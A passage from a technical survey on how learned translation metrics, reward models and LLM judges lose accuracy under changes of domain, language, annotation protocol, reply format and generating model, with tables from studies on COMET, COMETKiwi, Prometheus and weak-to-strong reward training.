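| Prism, with reference | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.074 | 0.074 |
| COMET 2021, DA | 0.309 | 0.284 | 0.167 | 0.116 |
| COMET 2021, DA then MQM | 0.328 | 0.249 | 0.186 | 0.081 |
| BLEURT | 0.214 | 0.100 | 0.072 | −0.068 |
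| GEMBA, prompted | 0.280 | 0.159 | 0.138 | −0.009 |

Prism scores an output by the probability that a translation model assigns to it. Neither Prism nor BERTScore learns from human ratings, and both kept most or all of their gain on biomedical text. The seven scorers trained on human ratings, three of which appear in the table, had an average gain of 0.145 on WMT text but only 0.051 on biomedical text, a loss of about two thirds.

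The size of this loss depends heavily on the baseline. From WMT to biomedical text, BLEU's tau rose from 0.134 to 0.213 while TER's fell from 0.140 to 0.100, so the surface measures cannot all work equally well in both domains. The average advantage of the seven trained scorers drops from 0.152 to 0.007 against BLEU alone, but only from 0.146 to 0.120 against TER alone. There is better evidence that the trained scorers lost accuracy than for how much they lost, because all seven had a lower tau on biomedical text, while BERTScore and Prism had a higher one. BLEURT and BERTScore had nearly the same tau on WMT text, but BLEURT's was less than half of BERTScore's on biomedical text.

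Even so, a COMET model had the highest tau of any scorer on the biomedical text, at 0.284. The organizers' claim that trained scorers are better therefore still holds for the best of them. The claim that trained scorers are robust does not, because results on WMT text overstate the benefit of using COMET elsewhere. Zouhar and colleagues tested only one new domain and had too few systems to measure system-level agreement. WMT's expert ratings also covered just three language pairs, so part of the difference may come from the languages.

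### Where the loss arises

Zouhar and colleagues tested their retrained versions of COMET on biomedical and WMT text to see whether training on WMT ratings had made it worse at scoring biomedical text. COMET was already weaker on biomedical text after one pass through the DA data, and further training made it only slightly worse. Tau on biomedical text was 0.282 after that pass, and 0.280, 0.282, 0.274 and 0.270 after one, two, four and eight added passes through WMT's MQM data. The same versions scored between 0.317 and 0.333 on WMT text.

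COMET's loss seems to come more from its training on the ratings than from its encoder's lack of medical knowledge. COMET and BERTScore both use XLM-RoBERTa. When the researchers trained that encoder further on biomedical text, BERTScore improved, but a COMET model built on it did not. Prism also improved when it used a better translation model. GEMBA's large loss is harder to interpret because its underlying model's training data may have included WMT ratings.

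Training COMET on 1,000 judgements from the new domain, biomedicine, raised its tau from 0.287 to 0.313, and training on 6,000 raised it to 0.328, averaged over eight training runs. The first 1,000 produced nearly two thirds of the gain. At the typical speed of 49 seconds per MQM segment in the ESA study, one expert would need about 14 hours to make 1,000 judgements.

This experiment shows that COMET's design can handle biomedical text, but it may overstate how much of the problem came from the domain. The training and test judgements came from the same project, which had only two to four annotators per language pair, so COMET could have learned those annotators' habits as well as medical vocabulary.

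### Chemistry, software and informal writing

*Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) criticizes earlier studies for changing the translation systems, annotators or evaluation conditions together with the domain. Noise in the new human ratings can then look like a failure of the scorer. Almaghout and colleagues found that agreement between annotators does vary substantially across language pairs and domains.

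Schmidt and colleagues recommend comparing a scorer's agreement with people against the agreement between the people themselves. Suppose a scorer has an agreement of 0.75 with raters on news, where the raters have 0.78 with each other, and 0.80 on chemistry, where the raters have 0.96. The scorer's raw agreement is higher on chemistry, but it falls much further short of the agreement between raters. In the study itself, scorers reached 0.78 to 0.83 on an unseen chemical domain, compared with 0.96 between annotators. The trained scorers' weakness on specialist text is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of the biomedical ratings.

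The evidence from localisation, the translation of software menus, manuals and product lists for a local market, is less clear. *LocQE* (Hämmerl, Bretschner and Wuebker, 2026) tested scorers on a company's records of human corrections to machine translations. COMETKiwi, the reference-free relative of COMET, preferred the corrected version in 53.1% of cases, barely above the 50% expected by chance. It picked the better translation in 66.2% of pairs from WMT 2024. A judge based on GPT-4.1 did worse than COMETKiwi on the localisation pairs.

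The two percentages are not fully comparable. The researchers kept a WMT pair only if its human scores were more than one standard deviation apart, which removed the hard cases, whereas a correction may change a single character. When the researchers had a sample of English-to-German translations rated again, the raters scored the human correction above the machine translation in 61% of cases, below it in 14%, and equal in the rest. Some of COMETKiwi's apparent mistakes therefore involve corrections that other people would not consider improvements.

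COMETKiwi also made more obvious mistakes. French typography requires a non-breaking space before an exclamation mark, but COMETKiwi's tokenizer does not distinguish it from an ordinary space, so two translations that differed only in that character received the same score. In another example, the source sentence contained a blank for the reader to fill in. COMETKiwi gave 78.89 to a German translation that kept the blank and 84.20 to one that filled it with an invented word. More ratings could correct the second error, but correcting the first would also require a new tokenizer.

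Style can affect scores much as topic does. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), researchers gave a translation system instructions about the audience and purpose of each text. A language-model judge then scored the translations higher, while XCOMET-XL, a version of COMET that also detects errors, scored them lower. The judge and COMET disagreed on 21% to 50% of conversations and social media posts, but on only about 10% of more formal texts. The researchers noticed that COMET gave lower scores to better translations when they were more informal. They pointed out that the reference translations were rather formal, which may have lowered the scores of informal output regardless of how COMET was trained.

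Learned scorers can still work when the source language is unfamiliar. In *Mitrasamgraha* (2026), two experts graded English translations of 100 Sanskrit sentences, and BLEURT and GEMBA scores agreed with their grades clearly better than BLEU and chrF scores did. The sample is small, and the test is a weak one for BLEURT, which compares the English output only with an English reference and does not use the Sanskrit source.

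### Learning which texts score low

A trained scorer can reduce its error without learning to tell good translations from bad ones. Suppose raters grade several translations of each source text. Let yᵢⱼ be the grade of translation j of text i, f the scorer's prediction, and a bar the average over the translations of one text. For each text, the average squared error splits exactly into two parts:

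mean of (fᵢⱼ − yᵢⱼ)² = (f̄ᵢ − ȳᵢ)² + mean of [(fᵢⱼ − f̄ᵢ) − (yᵢⱼ − ȳᵢ)]²

A translation's grade can be split into the average grade for translations of the same text and the translation's difference from that average. If differences between texts account for 80% of the variance in grades, a scorer that predicts every text's average and ignores the translations explains 80% of the variance. It could predict these averages from topic, language, length or style. For example, if social media posts received low grades in the training data, the scorer can learn to give low scores to anything that reads like one. Such cues are little help in judging which of two medical translations is better, and they may make scores too low in a new domain where the text is informal but well translated.

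Hämmerl and colleagues observed the two parts pulling against each other when they adapted COMETKiwi to localisation. They had no human grades to train on, so they made two kinds of label from the corrections. The first was an artificial score for each machine translation, based on its chrF++ similarity to the corrected version, with an extra penalty if the reviewer had to change a number or a web address. The second was a simple preference for the corrected version x⁺ over the original x⁻, with the loss

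max(0, 0.02 − (x⁺ − x⁻))

This loss is zero once the corrected version scores at least 0.02 higher, whatever the two scores are. The table compares the results of training on each kind of label. The last column uses ESA scores that professionals gave to translations of 300 segments into ten languages. Each segment had only one translation per language, so a high tau requires scores that are comparable between texts.

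| Labels used to adapt COMETKiwi | Prefers the corrected version | Tau with professionals' scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.1% | 0.107 |
| 15,000 artificial scores | 51.1% | 0.145 |
| 15,000 preferences | 66.9% | 0.044 |
| 10,000 scores and 5,000 preferences | 59.6% | 0.135 |

Training on scores alone made COMETKiwi better at comparing different texts but slightly worse at choosing between translations of the same text. Training on preferences alone had the opposite effect, because the model's scores shrank to a narrow band just wide enough to satisfy the loss. Training on a mixture of scores and preferences improved both abilities. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance, but the two kinds of label differ greatly in their effects.

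These results support the explanation but do not prove that it accounts for the biomedical losses, because Zouhar and colleagues did not break those losses down this way. Either way, a team that wants to pick the best of several medical translations should collect ratings of competing translations of the same text, because single ratings of many different texts would mainly train the scorer to predict which texts are difficult.

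The mixed training lowered COMETKiwi's result on ACES, a broad collection of translation errors, from 17.94 to 11.97, although it slightly raised accuracy on the WMT pairs. Another approach is to give the model examples from the new domain without changing its weights. *COMET-poly* (2025) describes a version of COMET that receives the translation to be graded along with other translations and the scores people gave them. This context improved its scores, and the researchers consider it a promising way to adapt to a new domain immediately.

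### Equal quality with unequal scores

Developers of multilingual translation systems often average a scorer's results over all target languages. This assumes that the scorer deducts as much for an error in Lao as for the same error in German, a case of measurement invariance. Testing the assumption requires translations of equal quality in several languages, which the researchers behind *XQ-MEval* (2026) built in four steps:

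1. They took 102 English sentences with professional translations into nine languages.
2. GPT-4o inserted single major errors into each translation: an addition, an omission, a mistranslation or a phrase left in English.
3. Native speakers removed unsuitable errors. Two speakers had to approve each error in six of the languages, while one speaker checked Lao, Sinhala and Vietnamese.
4. The researchers combined up to five errors per translation. Each error costs five MQM points, so translations with equally many errors have the same MQM score in every language.

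They then computed each scorer's average for every language and divided the standard deviation of the nine averages by their mean. This coefficient of variation would be zero for a scorer with the same average in every language.

| Scorer | One error | Three errors | Five errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMETKiwi-22 | 2.4% | 2.7% | 3.8% |
| COMET-22 | 2.5% | 5.1% | 7.6% |
| BLEURT-20 | 1.6% | 7.3% | 13.8% |
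| chrF++ | 7.6% | 12.0% | 16.2% |
| xCOMET-XL | 10.0% | 20.5% | 28.7% |
| MetricX-23 | 22.8% | 23.8% | 24.0% |

The rows don't give a fair ranking of the scorers, because the coefficient depends on where each scale has its zero. Averages of 0.1 and 0.2 are as far apart as averages of 0.8 and 0.9, but their coefficient is much larger. MetricX gives good translations scores close to zero, which inflates its coefficients. Comparisons within a row are safer. For most scorers, the gap between languages widens as errors accumulate, because scores fall faster in some languages than in others. The surface measure chrF++ shows the same pattern, so training on human ratings cannot be the only cause.

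Such differences can reverse a comparison between systems. Suppose a scorer deducts 0.02 points per error in German and 0.06 in Lao. System A makes three errors per sentence in German and one in Lao, while system B makes one in German and two in Lao. B makes three errors in total and A makes four, but B loses 0.14 points and A loses only 0.12, so A gets the higher average score.

The researchers propose converting each language's scores to z-scores before averaging them, using the scorer's mean and standard deviation for that language on the constructed translations. Using the mean score of the system's own output instead would also erase any real difference in quality between, for example, its German and Lao translations. The proposed correction raised COMET-22's tau for single translations pooled over nine languages from 0.42 to 0.48, and COMETKiwi-22's from 0.44 to 0.45.

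The correction was developed and tested on the same constructed data, so it may help less with real translations. Translations with equal MQM scores may also differ in how much they harm the reader, because one omission may remove a word and another a whole clause. The four error types account for 46.3% of the errors in existing MQM data and leave out grammar and style, where languages differ most visibly. The study is therefore better evidence that averages across languages can mislead than of how much they do in practice.

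### How good the translations are

A scorer's accuracy can also change within a single domain and language. Deviyani and Diaz (2025), in *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy*, illustrate this with two imaginary scorers. The first is right in 90% of comparisons in two settings and 30% in a third, while the second is right in 70% in all three. Both average 70%, but a team working in the third setting should choose the second scorer.

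To measure such differences without paying raters, the researchers damaged existing outputs, for instance by deleting a word, swapping two words or asking a language model to make the text worse. They made four damaged versions y′ of each translation y. Local accuracy is the share of pairs in which the scorer μ gives the original a higher score, computed for each input x and averaged over the inputs in a setting:

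local accuracy = average over x of the share of pairs with μ(x, y) > μ(x, y′)

The accuracy of every translation scorer tested varied significantly with the system that produced the translations. On English-to-German output, accuracy rose almost linearly with the MQM score, so the scorers did worst on poor translations. The ranking of the scorers also changed from system to system. In speech recognition, accuracy varied between speakers too, but the ranking stayed much the same. Deviyani and Diaz suggest that the ranking held steady because a recording usually has one correct transcript, so all the scorers measure nearly the same thing.

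The weak results on poor translations may partly reflect the method. Deleting a word clearly damages an excellent translation but may not make a garbled one any worse, and no human checked the pairs. Deviyani and Diaz imagine a team that uses BLEU while its system is still poor and switches to COMET later, but they did not test whether this leads to better decisions.

In *Dynamic Meta-Metrics*, Zhang, Vasselli and colleagues (2026) tried to exploit such variation by combining scorers with weights that depend on the source text. In models trained on four years of WMT data, BLEU had the most influence for the shortest segments (median seven tokens), MetricX-24 for news, and COMET for long literary passages. But separate weights barely helped the best method, a small neural network, whose accuracy on single segments in the 2025 data was 0.576 with or without them. Zhang and colleagues also warn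 that a combination fitted this way may learn how each scorer's scale behaves in a domain without coming closer to human judgement.

Scorers could also have lost accuracy on the biomedical translations partly because these differed from WMT's in how frequent and serious their errors were. Separating the effect of translation quality from the effect of domain would require news and medical translations with similar errors, graded by the same people.

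## Reward models and language-model judges under new preference data and formats

The effect of the domain is even harder to isolate for chatbots than for translation. Developers train and test most chatbot scorers on preference datasets, collections of pairwise choices between replies. The builders of a dataset decide who compares the replies, which models write them, and what counts as better. These decisions set both the annotation protocol and the domain, so applying a scorer to another dataset usually changes both.

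*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes how much three public datasets of helpfulness preferences differ. Lengths in the table are averages in tokens.

| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Prompt length | Length of the preferred reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | People picked one of two replies | 162 | 56 |
| HelpSteer3 | Several people graded how strongly they preferred one reply | 565 | 389 |
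| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 evaluated replies on several dimensions | 182 | 275 |

The preferred reply is the longer one in 56% to 59% of pairs in these helpfulness datasets, but in only 34% to 43% of pairs in three harmlessness datasets. A scorer that always picked the longer reply would beat chance on helpfulness and do worse than chance on harmlessness.

The protocol also includes the format of the question. A pairwise judge picks the better of two replies, while a pointwise judge grades one reply at a time. People's ratings often conflict with their choices, as in the experiments with Alpaca replies, and a judge trained on one format may fail in the other.

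### Judges in an unfamiliar format

In an early study of this question, *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) ran four open judges on the tests used by each judge's developers. The judges were fine-tuned models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, and each one's developers had found it comparable to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 on their own test. On the PandaLM test, a judge picks the better of two replies and is scored against people's choices, while on the Prometheus test it grades a single reply and is scored against GPT-4's grades.

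| Judge | Format in training | PandaLM test, accuracy | Prometheus test, Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | Pairwise | 68.2% | 0.398 |
| PandaLM-7B | Pairwise | 69.0% | 0.417 |
| Auto-J-13B | Both | 72.2% | 0.614 |
| Prometheus-13B | Pointwise | 29.0% | 0.864 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | | 64.4% | 0.636 |
| GPT-4, prompted | | 75.8% | 0.742 |

JudgeLM did almost as well as PandaLM on PandaLM's own test, so new data in a familiar format barely lowered its performance. But PandaLM scored only 66.4% on JudgeLM's test, where JudgeLM scored 82.4%. Performance fell more when the format changed. Prometheus had the highest correlation with GPT-4's grades but chose the better reply in only 29.0% of pairs.

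Some of that loss came from the unfamiliar question. When Prometheus graded each reply separately and the researchers compared the grades, its accuracy on the PandaLM test rose from 29.0% to 45.3%. Prometheus still scored far below the other judges, perhaps because many pairs received equal grades, or because the replies differed from those in its training data. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the tests differ in their prompts, replies and labels as well as their format.

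New instructions had little effect on the fine-tuned judges. Auto-J identified invented facts in answers with 58.3% accuracy when its prompt named this criterion and 59.6% with its usual prompt. The specific prompt did help when Auto-J compared safe and unsafe replies, raising its accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%. Huang and colleagues also trained DeBERTa, an encoder that outputs only a label or score, on each judge's data. It nearly matched or beat the original judge on three of the four tests, which supports their view that fine-tuning had turned the judges into classifiers for one task.

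### The same material in two formats

*Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of format much better. The researchers began with replies labelled for whether they met a criterion, such as being free of hallucinations. For each one, a language model wrote another reply to the same question, intended to receive the opposite label. A second model judged the pair in both orders, and the researchers kept the pair only if both verdicts matched the intended labels. They then trained Qwen3-8B on single replies, on pairs, or on both, and tested it only on single replies. The scores are macro-F1 averaged over six criteria. Macro-F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and gives the two labels equal weight.

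| Training | Macro-F1 on single replies |
|---|---|
| None | 74.5 |
| Pairs only | 75.9 |
| Single replies only | 87.9 |
| Both together | 90.4 |

Training on pairs of replies produced a gain of only 1.4 points, compared with 13.4 for single replies, even though the questions and criteria were the same and half the replies in the pairs came from the single-reply data. A judge can tell which of two replies is closer to meeting a criterion without knowing where the pass mark lies, and reward models have the same limitation.

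Adding pairs to single replies still raised the average from 87.9 to 90.4. The two replies in a pair are meant to differ only in whether they meet the criterion, so they show the judge which feature decides the label. The gain was 4.7 points for hallucinations but only 0.9 for leaks of unsafe content, which is within the variation between grading runs.

Training one judge on both formats also worked better than training two judges and averaging their weights, which reached 86.6 at best. Zangooei and colleagues explain this by how sharply each format's loss rises around its best setting. For a single parameter, suppose the pointwise loss is lowest at a and the pairwise loss at b, with curvatures h₁ and h₂. If w is the share of pointwise examples, joint training settles at

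(w h₁ a + (1 − w) h₂ b) / (w h₁ + (1 − w) h₂)

With a = 0, b = 1, h₁ = 4, h₂ = 1 and equal shares, the result is 0.2, close to the value that pointwise grading needs. Averaging the two separate judges with equal weights gives 0.5, because it doesn't account for how little the pairwise loss depends on this parameter. The earlier Prometheus 2 project found that averaging worked better than joint training, but its pairs came from a separate collection. Which method works better may therefore depend on how a developer builds the pairs.

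### Distracting features and forced choices

A judge may reach different conclusions when it compares two replies than when it scores each one separately. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) prompted four open language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters to judge pairs of replies from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations. Another model then rewrote the reply each judge had rejected to sound more assertive, use more words or flatter the user, and the judge evaluated the pair again.

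About 35% of verdicts flipped in favour of the rewritten reply when the judges chose between the replies directly, compared with about 9% when they scored each reply separately from 1 to 7. All three kinds of rewriting had nearly the same effect. The two largest judges were no more stable than the two small ones, flipping 37.8% and 32.3% of their pairwise verdicts compared with 32.8% and 38.0%.

This experiment counts how often a judge changed its earlier verdict. These changes are not necessarily errors, since some of the first verdicts may have been wrong and some rewritten replies may really have been better.

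Tripathi and colleagues ran a second experiment with a known correct verdict. GPT-4 wrote replies that followed three formatting instructions, such as using exactly three paragraphs, and the researchers checked this with a program. They then added the same distracting features without breaking the instructions. They told the judges to consider only whether the replies followed the instructions, so the correct verdict was a tie. Pointwise judges gave the two replies identical scores in 84.6% to 93.2% of cases, but pairwise judges declared a tie in only 2.4% to 7.3%, although the prompt offered that option.

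This is stronger evidence that direct comparison can produce a preference where the criterion gives no reason for one. But a pointwise judge that gave every reply a 7 would also tie all of these pairs, so the high tie rates don't show that pointwise judges would detect a broken instruction.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, tested language-model judges on replies close in quality. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judged 29 pairs of good replies, comparing each pair 50 times and grading each reply 50 times. Their average grades for the two replies differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a 10-point scale, yet both judges regularly picked a winner. On average, 13.6% of comparisons went against the judge's own majority verdict for that pair. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning reversed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested.

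Yagubyan concludes that a forced choice can exaggerate weak or nonexistent differences. But the grades may also have hidden real differences that a direct comparison could detect, since most replies received grades above 9, which left little room at the top of the scale. One judge gave the same verdict all 50 times on 8 of the 29 pairs, and the other did so on 10. Without independent labels, the experiment can't establish which format was right. It also covers few pairs and only two small models from one company. Yagubyan deliberately chose close pairs, so verdicts on ordinary pairs may be more stable.

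Coarse grades may explain part of both studies' results. Suppose a judge's impressions of two replies are 8.2 and 8.1, and a confident tone adds 0.2 to the second. The second reply then wins a direct comparison by 8.3 to 8.2. Under pointwise grading in whole numbers, both replies get an 8 with or without the confident tone, so the grades show neither the bias nor the real difference. A team that rewards a model for winning direct comparisons therefore risks teaching it to sound confident, while one that uses coarse grades may give it no signal when its replies are similar.

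### From one preference dataset to another

Le and colleagues tested the effect of changing the source of the preference data while keeping the pairwise format. They studied weak-to-strong training, in which a small model stands in for human supervisors who can't fully assess a more capable system. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on half of a dataset with its original labels, had it label the other half, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on those weak labels. For comparison, they trained the same large model directly on original labels.

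The next table gives the percentage of pairs that each large Llama model ordered correctly, averaged over three runs. Unless the training and test datasets match, the model had no examples from the test dataset.

| Training dataset | Labels | HelpSteer3 test | Anthropic Helpful test | UltraFeedback test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | Original | 79.34 | 60.98 | 73.50 |
| HelpSteer3 | Weak | 75.74 | 54.42 | 68.69 |
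| Anthropic Helpful | Original | 67.76 | 72.64 | 71.47 |
| Anthropic Helpful | Weak | 68.85 | 72.60 | 70.49 |
| UltraFeedback | Original | 71.26 | 64.67 | 77.31 |
| UltraFeedback | Weak | 70.27 | 62.74 | 76.68 |

The model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels scored 79.34% on new pairs from HelpSteer3 and 60.98% on Anthropic Helpful. This 18-point drop overstates the effect of changing datasets, because even a model trained on Anthropic Helpful scored only 72.64% there. The 11.66-point gap between the two models on Anthropic Helpful is a fairer estimate.

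The same method separates the effect of weak labels from the effect of the dataset. Let A be accuracy on the new dataset:

A(new data, original labels) − A(old data, weak labels)
= [A(new data, original labels) − A(old data, original labels)]
+ [A(old data, original labels) − A(old data, weak labels)]

Moving from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful causes a total loss of 18.22 points (72.64 − 54.42), with 11.66 due to learning from a different dataset and 6.56 due to weak labels. Averaged over all moves within the helpfulness and harmlessness categories and over two model families, the total loss is 6.37 points, with 5.22 due to the dataset and 1.15 due to weak labels. Better labels on the original dataset would therefore have removed less than a fifth of the average loss.

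A test on new pairs from the training dataset would miss most of this. On Anthropic Helpful, the model trained on weak labels scored within 0.04 points of the one trained on original labels, but both did much worse on HelpSteer3 than a model trained on that dataset. Le and colleagues acknowledge they can't identify the cause, because the prompts, replies, annotators and criteria all changed together.

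They also tried to reduce the loss of accuracy with ANCHOR, which adds a training penalty that grows with the squared distance between the model's internal representations of the replies and those of the original pretrained model. The penalty is meant to keep the model from discarding general knowledge while it learns one dataset's preferences. With weak labels from HelpSteer3, ANCHOR raised accuracy on Anthropic Helpful from 54.42% to 61.15%, about the same as with the original labels.

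On average, ANCHOR cut the loss from weak labels from 1.15 points to 0.23, but the 5.22-point loss from the change of dataset remained. It did not help in every case. A Qwen model moved from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful scored 56.82%, below the 59.43% of the small model that had supplied its labels.

### Newer replies and unfamiliar questions

A judge can become less accurate even when a team keeps the same criterion and annotators, because newer language models write different replies. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured this using questions with known answers, so that the meaning of "better" stayed fixed. Each pair of replies came from the same model, one correct and one incorrect, so that judges could not rely on differences in style between models.

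The researchers divided the models that wrote the replies into older, weaker ones and newer, stronger ones. They fine-tuned three judges on replies from one group or the other. A judge received credit for a pair only if it picked the correct reply in both orders, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The table gives the competition mathematics results, in percent, for Mistral-24B, the largest judge. Its training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), teaches a model to favour correct judgements over incorrect ones.

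| Judge | Older replies, new questions | Newer replies, new questions | Older replies, familiar questions | Newer replies, familiar questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 40.75 | 38.03 | 41.00 | 37.69 |
| Trained on older replies | 68.56 | 65.36 | 76.57 | 72.16 |
| Trained on newer replies | 66.30 | 69.73 | 73.75 | 79.12 |

On new questions, the judge trained on older replies lost 3.20 points of accuracy when the replies came from newer models. The judge with no fine-tuning lost 2.72 points on the same material, so newer models may make mistakes that are harder to spot, though the paper takes such drops as a sign that judges do not adapt to newer models. Retraining is a cleaner test because the test pairs stay the same. It raised accuracy on the newer replies by 4.37 points, from 65.36% to 69.73%.

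Retraining on newer replies raised accuracy on new mathematics questions by 0.3 to 7.6 points across all three judges and three training methods. According to the paper's text, the largest gain came from Mistral-24B trained with DPO, but its table of accuracies shows the largest gain for the smaller Ministral-8B, trained with a combination of DPO and supervised fine-tuning (learning to reproduce correct judgements). The gains were smaller on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. The retrained judges also remained usable for older replies, where their accuracy in mathematics changed by −3.3 to +2.1 points.

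Unfamiliar questions affected Mistral-24B's accuracy more than newer replies did. After training on newer replies, it scored 79.12% on fresh replies to questions from its training data but 69.73% on new questions, a difference of 9.39 points. Before fine-tuning, the judge did about equally well on both sets, so the new questions were not harder in general. A developer who tests a judge with new replies to old questions could therefore overestimate its accuracy on new questions by more than retraining would add.

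Training an existing judge further on newer replies worked less well than starting again. One more round of DPO on newer replies raised accuracy on new questions by 3.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.7 for Mistral-24B, and made no difference for Ministral-8B. The paper describes the improvement as consistent, which is more favourable than these results.

Ageing reduced the benefit of fine-tuning, but the outdated version of Mistral-24B still scored 65.36%, far above the original model's 38.03%. However, the experiment covers only questions with verifiable answers, and tastes in style or helpfulness may change in ways that correctness does not.

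### What a benchmark score predicts

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a public benchmark. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, which introduced a family of open reward models, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found only weak correlations among benchmarks, so the benchmarks do not all measure one general ability to recognize good replies. Some disagreement is reasonable, since a safety benchmark and a math benchmark may rank reward models differently, but it makes a high score on one benchmark weak evidence of general quality.

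A reward model's benchmark accuracy has predictive validity if it predicts how useful the reward model is to a language model. One such use is best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N replies to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy on its benchmark predicts success at this task. Le and colleagues observed the same on a small scale. ANCHOR had the highest pairwise accuracy of three training methods on UltraFeedback and was also the best at choosing among four replies, where it beat ordinary training on weak labels by an average of 2.22 points.

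A reward model's success in training was harder to predict. *RewardBench 2* found that it also depends on whether the reward model and the language model being trained share a lineage, such as a common base model. A developer who picks the top-ranked reward model may therefore get worse results than one who picks a less accurate reward model related to the language model they are training.

The two uses place different demands on rewards. Best-of-N selection needs only the right reply at the top of a fixed set, so the size of the gaps between rewards doesn't matter. In training, the rewards determine how strongly the language model changes, and its replies change as it learns. Razin and colleagues show why high accuracy may not be enough. They consider the variance of the rewards over replies y that the language model π itself produces for a prompt x:

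variance = average over y from π of (r(x, y) − r̄(x))²

Here r̄(x) is the average reward for those replies. If the variance is very low, training is slow however accurate the reward model is.

Suppose a language model produces a good reply and a bad reply equally often, and a benchmark contains both, plus two excellent replies from stronger models. One reward model scores the good reply 0.51, the bad one 0.50, and the excellent ones 0.90 and 0.95, ranking every pair correctly. A second reward model ranks the two excellent replies in the wrong order but scores the good reply 0.80 and the bad one 0.20. The second is less accurate on the benchmark, but the variance of its rewards for the language model's own replies is 0.09, compared with 0.000025 for the first.

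A basic training method makes a reply more likely in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average. That margin is 0.005 under the first reward model and 0.30 under the second, so the second gives a signal 60 times as strong. Some methods rescale rewards, which can reduce this difference.

In this example, the benchmark misleads because it tests replies that the language model never writes. Another language model that did write the excellent replies would learn the wrong preference between them from the second reward model, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for both. Razin and colleagues also show that a reward model that works well for training one language model can work poorly for training another. Shared lineage may help because a related reward model separates the language model's own replies better, but the benchmark results alone don't establish that this is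 the reason.

### Do large general models avoid these problems?

A developer could prompt a large general model instead of fine-tuning a judge. No single preference dataset determines such a model's criteria, so its judgments should be less tied to one group of annotators or one format. Results from 2024 support this. GPT-4 did well in both formats and did better than the four fine-tuned judges on LLMBar, whose hardest pairs contain a wrong reply that looks better than the right one. GPT-4 picked the right reply in 64% to 77% of these pairs, depending on the set, while the fine-tuned judges did so in 17% to 47%, mostly well below chance.

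That comparison does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned judges were built on much smaller and weaker models. Singh and colleagues compared the same model before and after fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned version did far better, even on replies from newer models. For a fixed criterion such as mathematical correctness, a fine-tuned judge can therefore lose some accuracy on new material and still be more accurate than the same model without fine-tuning.

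Format affects general models too. The judges in the experiments on distracting features were general models not fine-tuned for judging, and the larger ones flipped about a third of their pairwise verdicts. The leading models of 2026 may be more stable, but those experiments did not include them.

A general judge can also apply a different criterion from the one a team has in mind. Zangooei and colleagues gave recent models the same six tasks as their fine-tuned judges, with instructions but no examples. GPT 5.6 averaged 76.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash 78.6, compared with 90.4 for the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter judges. GPT 5.6 trailed most on "AI-ness", a criterion based on a collection of human and ChatGPT answers, scoring 35.9 compared with 74.2 for the fine-tuned judge. That task explains only part of the difference, since without it GPT 5.6 would average 84.1 and the fine-tuned judges 93.6.

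The fine-tuned judges had an advantage because they were trained on the same six collections that supplied the test items, separately for each criterion. The result is good evidence that a large model's default standard may not match a team's own, but it provides no evidence that the small judges would keep their lead on other data. GPT 5.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash already beat them at checking the inputs to software tools.

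Huang and colleagues suggest accepting the fine-tuned judge's verdict when it assigns that verdict a high probability, and sending the remaining cases to GPT-4. This matched GPT-4's accuracy at half the cost of sending it every case. The method relies on the fine-tuned judge assigning lower probabilities to its wrong verdicts, and a team would have to check that again whenever the prompts or the models being graded change.

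## The 2025 and 2026 translation evaluations, where protocol, languages and systems changed together

WMT's evaluation uses new texts, translation systems and human ratings every year, so it can't change one condition while holding the others fixed. Between 2024 and 2026 the organizers also changed the languages, the annotation protocol and the measure of segment-level agreement, and the ranking of the scorers changed considerably.

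### Learned scorers in the lead in 2024

*Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) examined whether scorers could still be trusted now that large language models produced many of the translations. It tested 26 scorers on English to German, English to Spanish and Japanese to Chinese, using MQM ratings. Each scorer's final result was the average of its system-level and segment-level agreement on the three pairs.

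Scorers trained on human ratings did best. A weighted combination of several scorers reached 0.725, just ahead of MetricX-24 (0.721) and XCOMET (0.719). COMET-22, by then two years old, reached 0.688, ahead of YiSi-1 (0.630), chrF (0.608) and BLEU (0.589). The organizers found no problem with using fine-tuned scorers on language models' translations.

The segment-level part of this test was weaker than it looks because English to Spanish barely separated the scorers. All 26 had an accuracy between 0.680 and 0.689, and the control scorer that sees only the source text had 0.680. The best system averaged 0.12 error points per segment, so raters gave most pairs of translations the same score, which left few differences for a scorer to detect. The evidence that learned scorers are better at judging single translations came from the other two language pairs.

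The 2024 protocol also contained a mistake. For German and Spanish, raters compared translations of speech with an automatic transcript that contained recognition errors. They could therefore mark errors in an accurate translation of the words actually spoken. The human translation into Spanish had 2.42 error points on speech and at most 0.20 in the other domains. Some systems that used the faulty transcript also did badly on speech, so the mistake probably explains only part of this gap.

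### Harder texts, more languages and a new main protocol

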